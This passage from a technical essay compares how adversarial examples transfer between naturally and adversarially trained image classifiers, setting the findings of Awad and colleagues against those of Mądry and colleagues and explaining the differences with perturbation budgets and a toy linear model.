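A source that resists perturbations of length 0.1 is hardly robust, since a budget of 16/255 allows a length of about 24 on a photograph of the usual size. This small amount of adversarial training probably removes weaknesses that depend on the source's exact weights, much as sharpness-aware minimisation did in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Success against natural networks fell when the source was trained beyond the best setting, which was about 0.1 for convolutional targets. Springer and colleagues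 propose that a very robust source does not use the non-robust features that natural targets still use, so its examples do not alter those features. Against targets trained to resist perturbations of length 3, success kept rising with the source's robustness.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, concluded that adversarial training could make a population of networks easier to attack with examples made on other members. They adversarially trained 36 ImageNet architectures and made adversarial examples on naturally and adversarially trained versions of four small ones. They tested the examples on both versions of eight larger architectures.

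| Source | Target | Average clean accuracy of targets | Average accuracy under attack | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 13.2% | 51.2 |
| Adversarially trained | Natural | 78.3% | 26.6% | 51.7 |
| Natural | Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 48.1% | 16.2 |
| Natural | Natural | 78.3% | 32.9% | 45.4 |

Awad and colleagues emphasise the 13.2%, but adversarially trained sources reduced the accuracy of both kinds of target by about 51 points. The adversarially trained targets ended lower because their initial accuracy was lower.

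No pair in this study consists of copies, but the advantage of robust sources over natural ones reversed between closely related networks. Examples from a natural DenseNet121 reduced a natural DenseNet201 to 8.5% accuracy, compared with 12.0% for examples from the adversarially trained DenseNet121. Natural sources were also more effective between two EfficientNets (14.4% against 22.9%) and two vision transformers (33.9% against 39.5%). Copies are even more closely related, and in experiments by Mądry and colleagues the natural source was far better against a natural copy. An attacker who knows the target's architecture and knows that it is naturally trained therefore has little reason to use a highly robust substitute.

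### Why the findings seem to conflict

Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training reduces transfer, while Awad and colleagues found that it increases it. The studies differ mainly in their perturbation budgets. Mądry and colleagues used the same budget for training and attack, whereas Awad and colleagues trained at 2/255 and attacked at 16/255. A white-box PGD attack at only 5/255 reduced Awad and colleagues' eight adversarially trained targets to between 6% and 13% accuracy, so those networks had almost no robustness left at 16/255.

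Whether an example transfers depends on how far the source's attack moves the image, how far the image must move before the target misclassifies it, and how well the two networks' gradients align. Suppose, as an invented example, that a naturally trained network misclassifies an image moved 1 unit along the network's own gradient, and an adversarially trained network does so after 6 units. Suppose also that the cosine between gradients is 0.4 for two naturally trained copies, 0.7 for two adversarially trained copies and 0.1 for one of each. In the linear model, the attack moves the image along the target's gradient by the perturbation's length times the cosine.

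| Source | Target | Units needed | Effect at length 8 | Effect at length 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Natural | 1 | 3.2, fooled | 6.4, fooled |
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 6 | 5.6, not fooled | 11.2, fooled |
| Natural | Adversarially trained | 6 | 0.8, not fooled | 1.6, not fooled |
| Adversarially trained | Natural | 1 | 0.8, not fooled | 1.6, fooled |

At length 8, attacks transfer only between the two naturally trained copies, which is roughly the pattern Mądry and colleagues found. At length 16, every attack transfers except the one from a naturally trained source to an adversarially trained target, which was also the weakest combination in the study by Awad and colleagues. The networks are the same in both columns, and the adversarially trained copies are more alike than the naturally trained ones at both lengths.

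An experiment could measure likeness without this confusion by giving each kind of network a budget at which white-box attacks succeed equally often. No published experiment on copies seems to have done so, but two results allow a rough comparison. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, attacks fooled a naturally trained ResNet-50 on about a third of images, but only 36% of the successful attacks had more than a slight effect on its copies. The PGD-trained wide network of Mądry and colleagues lost a similar amount of accuracy when attacked with its own adversarial examples, and examples made on a copy caused 62% as large a drop. The criterion for the ResNet-50 was looser, requiring only that the copies' outputs shift, not that their labels change, so adversarially trained copies probably do share more of their remaining weakness. The architectures and attacks also differ, so the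 size of the gap is uncertain.
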